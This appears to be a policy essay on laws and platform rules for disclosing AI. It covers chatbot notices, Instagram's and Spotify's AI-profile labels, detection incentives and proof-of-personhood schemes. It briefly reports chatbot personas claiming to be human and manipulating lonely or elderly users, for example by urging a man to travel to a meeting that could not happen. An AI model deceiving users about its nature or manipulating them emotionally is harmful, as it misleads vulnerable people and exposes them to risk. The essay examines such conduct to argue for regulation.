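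In China, the company would have to inform him effectively that Rosa was an AI and give prominent warnings for older users. If it persuaded him to travel to a lunch that could not happen, it might also be guilty of manipulating him into an unreasonable decision. Even if he was seriously hurt on the way, the fine would be at most 200,000 yuan.

From January 2027, New York would forbid Rosa's answer if the user were 15. The 78-year-old would still have to rely on the opening notice or on general laws against deceiving consumers.

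### Whether notices are any use

Critics of these laws have two good objections. People stop noticing notices that appear all the time, and they become attached to chatbots even when they know the chatbots are artificial.

The Commission accepts the first and calls it "banner blindness". It wants notices proportionate to the risk so that people do not learn to ignore them. Banner blindness counts against a permanent label in small type or a stream of identical pop-ups, but much less against an honest reply to a question the user has just asked. It is also a reason to vary the wording of reminders according to what has just happened, as the Commission's rule on confusion implies.

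The objection about attachment is harder to answer. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York assemblymember Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to treat it as human anyway. He expected a reminder to interrupt that process. This is plausible for someone who chats all evening, but most attachment may not form that way. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot grew sadder at goodbyes over the month, although each chat lasted no more than ten minutes, far too short to trigger a reminder set for three continuous hours.

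New York's opening notice would have appeared in every conversation, but the participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot because they had joined a study of one. People can grieve when a chatbot says goodbye even if they know it is a chatbot. A reminder that nobody is there might even hurt a lonely person who has just described a bereavement. A notice about a crisis line would be more useful at that moment.

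Lawmakers should therefore not expect notices to prevent attachment, and a company should not be able to rebut a complaint about manipulation by pointing to its label. China's ban on obstructing users who try to leave a conversation and Washington's limits on emotional sales pitches are better suited to that problem. But a clear answer can correct a false belief like Wongbandue's, even in someone who still likes the chatbot.

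It is also unusually easy to check whether a persona admits to being an AI. An inspector can open an account, ask the persona in 20 different ways whether it is human, and count the false answers. Checking whether a company aims to make users dependent on its service requires access to its training data, internal tests and staff messages, which regulators have so far obtained mostly through lawsuits.

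## 2026: Profile labels on Instagram and other platforms

The EU's Article 50 does not require social networks to label AI accounts that other people run, so what users learn about those accounts depends mostly on each network's own rules. Instagram changed its rules three times in 2026. It started with an optional tag, and by December it was withholding recommendations from people who did not disclose realistic AI content.

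### From "AI creator" to "AI-generated profile"

On 4 May, Instagram announced a test of an "AI creator" label for people who "often create with AI", according to Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label is a step*. Account owners switched the label on in their settings, and it then appeared on their profile and beside their posts elsewhere in the app. Hill, in *Instagram tests an ‘AI creator’ badge and leaves it up to creators*, gives the wording as "This profile posts content that was generated or modified with AI", which is more definite than the older "AI info" notice on individual posts.

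MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* reports that a post with an "AI info" notice would show that notice instead of the new label. Someone who came across the post in a feed would therefore see the vaguer label.

Owners also had little reason to use the new label, because it did not affect recommendations and Instagram did not penalise anyone for leaving it off. Even an honest owner could mislead people with it. "AI creator" might describe a real person who makes things with AI, so someone following an artificial model could read the label and still think she was real.

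On 31 August, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of accounts that needed it but didn't have it. The label covers profiles whose featured person "was generated or substantially created with AI", according to the definition quoted by Net Influencer. It appears on the profile and next to the account name on posts and Reels, Instagram's short videos (Gamble, *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*).

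Accounts that had the old label kept it under the new name, according to Android Central. This could mislabel some people who disclosed their AI use in May, because the old label was for anyone who often created with AI, while the new one is not meant for people who only use AI tools in their work. An illustrator who volunteered for the old label may now have one suggesting that she isn't a real person, unless she notices and removes it.

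### What the label leaves out

The new label describes the person in the pictures, not whoever writes the messages, but its name is easy to misread. In *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*, Hutchinson (2026) wrote that the change would make it easier to see "whether a profile is run by a human". If a journalist who covers social media can misread the label, many users will too.

| Account | Who writes the messages | Does it need the profile label? |
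|---|---|---|
| An AI-made comedian whose owner answers the comments | A person | Yes |
| Jess, the imaginary nurse, with an AI-made face and automatic replies | An AI | Yes, because of her face |
| A creator's AI double, which replies under her real photograph | An AI | No, though Meta labels the replies |
| A travel-tips account that an AI runs behind a logo | An AI | Probably not |

The first and last accounts show that the label does not reliably indicate whether an account is automated. The comedian's followers see a warning about AI even though they are talking to a human. The travel account has no label on its profile, but its followers may be talking to software. European law would require the AI to identify itself if it converses with them.

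The definition also depends on how the face was made. Miquela began as a computer-generated character in 2016, before today's image generators existed. A figure modeled by hand in 3D software can fool a follower as well as an AI-made one can, but it would not obviously count as "generated or substantially created with AI".

Instagram could fix most of this by stating the two facts separately, for example "This person is AI-generated" and "An AI writes the replies". The second is harder to verify because the network cannot inspect an outside operator's software. But Meta already knows whether an AI writes the replies for every AI double built with its own tools, and it could ask other owners when they apply the first label.

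### Finding the profiles that don't declare

Meta's labels for individual posts depend on technical signals in the file or on the uploader's honesty, as TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) explains. Many image generators add a marker that software can read, but Meta admits that people can remove it.

A profile gives Instagram more evidence than a single picture does. If a careless owner leaves the marker on each photograph with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 50 photographs keeps it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This method won't detect owners who routinely strip the marker from every file, and Instagram most needs to catch those owners. A real woman who used an AI tool on one holiday picture may also leave a marker, so Instagram can't treat a single marker as proof that she is artificial.

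The markers are of little use to viewers if platforms read them but don't show the result. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the main industry standard for recording how a file was made, told Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent". In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked the company for stronger detection tools, information about the origin of media "at scale", and separate rules for AI-generated material.

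When Instagram detects an unlabelled profile, it notifies the owner. The owner can check the Account Status page to see whether the profile has become ineligible for recommendations. If it has, people who don't follow it will no longer find its posts in Reels or Explore, but followers will still see them. The owner can make the profile eligible again by adding the label or winning an appeal.

A real person whom Instagram has wrongly flagged can appeal, which takes time and may fail, or she can satisfy the rule by falsely declaring that she is AI-generated. Someone whose income depends on sponsorships might well make the false declaration for a week or two. Instagram should restore a profile's reach while an appeal is pending, at least for accounts with years of posts.

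There are reasons to doubt the appeals. A study of pole-dancing creators, publicised by the London School of Economics, called Account Status "merely performative". It dealt with hidden restrictions on their content, not AI labels, but the tool is the same. Human reviewers alone don't solve the problem either. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, by Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), cites research in which the apparent demographic identity of the person shown significantly biased people moderating deepfaked LinkedIn profiles.

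### Enforcement since September

Instagram does not appear to have published how many profiles it has restricted, how many owners appealed or how many appeals succeeded. The best public evidence comes from the joke accounts that comedians exposed in October. The "Aylen Skye" profile still had no label more than a month after the rule began. This shows that a large, obvious case could go without a label, though it doesn't prove that Instagram was still recommending the account.

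That September, "Tiffany Sloane" grew so fast that recommendations must have helped. Either the account had the label and it did little harm, or the account didn't have it and Instagram was slow to notice.

On 2 December, Meta extended the penalty to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook. Its earlier rule required labels on realistic AI video and audio but, according to Meta's help page, not on images. An artificial model could therefore post only photographs and not have to label any of them individually. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that photorealistic still images now need a label too, and that Meta may prompt creators to add one before they publish. Accounts with several violations can lose recommendations for everything they post.

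Meta exempts minor edits and anything that nobody would mistake for real. The exemption covers the animated dramas about "cruel and messy fruits" that Dupré (2026) mentions in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Facebook adopted its own profile label at the same time. Social Media Today's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026) reports that "AI-generated Page" replaces Facebook's "AI creator" tag, and that Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without the new label will lose reach.

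Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the new rules well, because her publication, Futurism, had repeatedly found it failing to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. If Meta leaves up material that serious, it may also be slow to catch unlabeled AI profiles. Mistakenly limiting reach does less damage than mistakenly removing content, so Meta can act on weaker evidence, but it will then make more mistakes. Social Media Today's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) quotes Instagram conceding that its systems "may not always get this right", and Android Central recalls a glitch in which the app called users' friends AI.

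### When it pays to declare

Suppose an AI-generated travel influencer gets 100,000 views a week, 80,000 of them from recommendations to people who don't follow the account. If the owner hides that the influencer is AI-generated, Instagram may find out and stop recommending the account, which would lose it those 80,000 views. If the owner declares it, the account stays eligible for recommendations, but some viewers will scroll past once they know. Declaring gets the account more views on average only if the label loses it fewer views than 80,000 multiplied by the chance of detection.

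With a 30% chance of detection, an owner who hides loses an average of 0.3 × 80,000 = 24,000 views a week. An owner who would lose 15,000 views to the label therefore does better by declaring. One who would lose 30,000 does better by hiding, unless the chance of detection rises above 30,000 ÷ 80,000, or 37.5%.

Nobody outside Instagram knows how much the label reduces views. In the telephone experiments of 2019 and 2025, the losses from disclosure at the start of a call ranged from about 11% of responses to 80% of sales. If the influencer's losses fell anywhere in that range, the chance of detection needed to make honesty worthwhile would be somewhere between 14% and almost 100%. A feed is very different from a sales call, but the range shows how much the required chance of detection depends on the loss of views, which Instagram could measure and publish.

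Instagram promises not to reduce the reach of profiles that declare themselves. *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Adam Mosseri as saying, "We do not throttle the reach of AI content just for being AI content." He added that ranking is meant to match people with content they like. If viewers spend less time on labelled posts, the ranking system will presumably show those posts to fewer people, which the promise allows because it rules out only a deliberate penalty.

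The simple calculation also makes the rule look more effective than it is, because an owner who loses recommendations can get them back by adding the label. If the label reduces an account's views by 15,000 a week, an honest owner loses 150,000 views over ten weeks. A second owner leaves the label off, and Instagram is certain to catch the account after five weeks. That owner loses nothing for five weeks, then 80,000 views in one week without recommendations, then 15,000 in each of the last four weeks with the label. The total is 140,000, so leaving the label off is slightly better even when detection is certain.

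A minimum penalty would change this. If recommendations stayed off for four weeks, the second owner would lose 4 × 80,000 + 15,000 = 335,000 views, and would benefit from hiding only if the chance of detection were below about 45%. However, a real person whom Instagram had mistaken for an AI would also lose recommendations for four weeks. Instagram could reserve the longer penalty for owners who remove the label after a first warning or who have lost an appeal. The December rule on repeated violations takes a similar approach, though it concerns posts.

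### Spotify's different bargain

Spotify announced its own label on 11 August, saying that people dislike discovering that a seemingly human profile is artificial. Instagram gave almost the same reason three weeks later, but the two labels have quite different consequences. By default, Spotify excludes artists with an "AI Persona" badge from its editorial and algorithmic recommendations, including those who declare themselves. Listeners can still follow these artists, search for their music and play it.

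Spotify's badge reads "AI Persona" for artists who declare themselves and "Likely AI Persona" for those Spotify identifies, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*. Spotify planned to show the badges from mid-September on artist profiles, in search and on tracks in playlists. Its reviewers, helped by AI tools, look for photorealistic AI-generated identities among artists above a certain audience size. Artists can appeal, and listeners will later be able to report profiles. An animated band like Gorillaz should not get the badge, because its members aren't photorealistic and its fans know they are drawings.

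Declaring makes little commercial sense under these terms, since the only benefit is the more respectful badge. If the travel influencer were a singer with 80,000 weekly plays from recommendations, it would certainly lose all 80,000 by declaring. If it hid, its expected loss would be 80,000 multiplied by the chance of detection, which is smaller unless detection is certain and immediate.

Spotify evidently expects this, since it wrote that it "won't rely on self-disclosure alone". It can check more carefully than Instagram because artists below the audience threshold reach few listeners, and those who grow past it come up for review. The policy also protects listeners who never look at badges. Instagram's approach is better suited to a network that has too many profiles for people to review and needs owners to cooperate. Instagram would probably get fewer declarations if it copied Spotify's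 default.

Neither company's profile label covers how someone made the work. Spotify covers that in separate credits, and a human singer whose songs are entirely AI-generated doesn't need the badge. Some of Spotify's rivals focus on recordings instead of profiles. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reports that TIDAL tags tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and pays no royalties on them, while Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to declare AI content. Deezer, which detects such music itself, found that up to 85% of the streams on fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Where fraud is the main problem, withholding royalties is a more direct remedy than a badge.

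### The rules on 40 platforms

Gao and colleagues looked at how common such rules were before Instagram and Spotify introduced theirs. Between April and June 2025, they collected 2,518 web pages from 40 popular platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Stack Overflow and Pornhub, and narrowed them to 361 pages about AI-generated content. Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for such content, and the other 13 relied on their general rules.

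| What the platform does | Number of platforms, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Applies its existing rules to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Requires, encourages or adds disclosure labels | 18 |
| Gives users tools or advice about AI content | 17 |
| Restricts what its own AI tools can produce or how people share it | 14 |
| Limits earnings from AI content | 6 |
| Adds further restrictions on posting it | 5 |

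In all of these categories, the platforms were regulating pictures, videos and texts, not who or what operates an account. A bot that writes friendly comments might therefore satisfy every rule. Account rules may exist elsewhere, such as in spam policies, but the researchers would have collected those only if the pages mentioned AI.

The definitions differ so much that the same post can count as AI-generated on one site and not on another. TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio that AI has "generated or modified", while Pixiv, a Japanese art site, requires AI to have done all or most of the work. Only nine platforms defined the term, and only four had a dedicated policy page. A creator who posts the same lightly edited portrait on five platforms would have to read help pages and company blogs to find out where it needs a label.

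The study covers companies' written policies in mid-2025, not their practice. It found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered their own AI tools to users. Those companies are promoting the material they have to police, which may explain why so few of them restricted AI content that broke no other rule.

### What labels do to trust

Gao and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that labels can raise or lower engagement, trust and people's ability to recognise misleading content. A profile label probably does the most harm to accounts that depend on followers believing a particular person is real, so it would hurt an artificial woman who sells private messages more than one who demonstrates recipes.

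Users who get used to seeing labels on artificial people may also take a missing label as a sign that somebody is real. For example, if Instagram recommended 1,000 profiles of attractive strangers, of which 200 were AI-generated, and half of those 200 had the label, 100 of the 900 unlabelled profiles would be artificial. The chance that an unlabelled stranger is AI-generated would have fallen from 20% to about 11%, so users would be right to trust such profiles a little more, but not completely.

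The labels work less well against fraud. Suppose 40 of the 200 artificial profiles belong to swindlers, none of whom adds the label or gets caught. Before the labels, swindlers ran 4% of all profiles. Afterwards, they run 40 of the 900 unlabelled ones, or 4.4%. Because the labels removed only honest profiles from the unlabelled group, an unlabelled stranger is now slightly more likely to be a swindler, while users may trust that stranger much more.

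These numbers are invented, so they don't show whether real users draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. Instagram could test this by showing profile labels to some users and not others, then asking both groups to rate the same unlabelled profiles. It doesn't appear to have published such a test. Until it does, the company should avoid suggesting that an unlabelled profile has passed a check. EconoTimes reports that Meta admits it cannot label all AI content, and Meta should say this in the app, where users will see it.

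### Separate spaces for machines

Another option is to give AI accounts their own network. On Moltbook, a forum that Meta now owns, AI agents post and reply to one another. Readers know the site is for AI agents, so they don't need a label on every comment.

Moltbook has the opposite problem from Instagram, because it can't easily prove that its members are machines. Agents post by sending text through a software connection that people can also use. The site could set a puzzle that only a fast computer can solve in time, but a person could have an AI solve it and then write the post by hand. Even a genuine agent may be following its owner's orders to write something startling about machine consciousness, so a screenshot of such a post is weak evidence of what AI agents do on their own.

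This hardly matters to people who visit for entertainment, but it does matter to researchers who treat the posts as data and to anyone who assumes the agents reached their apparent agreement independently. The larger limitation is that a separate forum only attracts operators who are content with an audience of machines. Operators who want to sell holidays, win arguments or find lonely people will stay on the platforms that people use. Meta could still use the idea for its own characters by putting them in a clearly separate part of its apps, outside the inbox where people find their friends.

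### Proving that someone is human

Networks could also label accounts run by people. CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* reports that Spotify has started doing this with "Verified by Spotify", a badge for artists whose profiles show "signals of a real artist". Profiles that mainly represent AI personas were not eligible at launch. Spotify says the verified profiles include more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. Musicians have concerts, releases and a public career that a platform can check, but most Instagram users don't.

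Proof-of-personhood schemes try to do the same for everyone. They issue a digital credential showing that a real and distinct person is behind an account, ideally without revealing which person. World, one of the best known, scans people's irises. If each person can get only one credential, an operator who wants 30 fake commenters has to recruit 30 people or buy their credentials. That would make covert networks of accounts much more expensive.

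These credentials reduce privacy. People can't change their irises after a leak the way they can change a password. Even if a scheme stores no images, users have to trust a company's hardware and its promises. Using official identity documents avoids the scan but creates a record that a government or a hacker might connect to an anonymous account. Survivors of abuse and political dissidents have good reasons to post without such a record, and they would lose most if networks made the credential compulsory.

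The credential also doesn't show who is writing. A verified person can later let an AI run the account, as creators with AI doubles already do openly. Proof of personhood therefore makes most sense as an option for particular purposes, such as online polls, where the number of people matters more than who typed the words.
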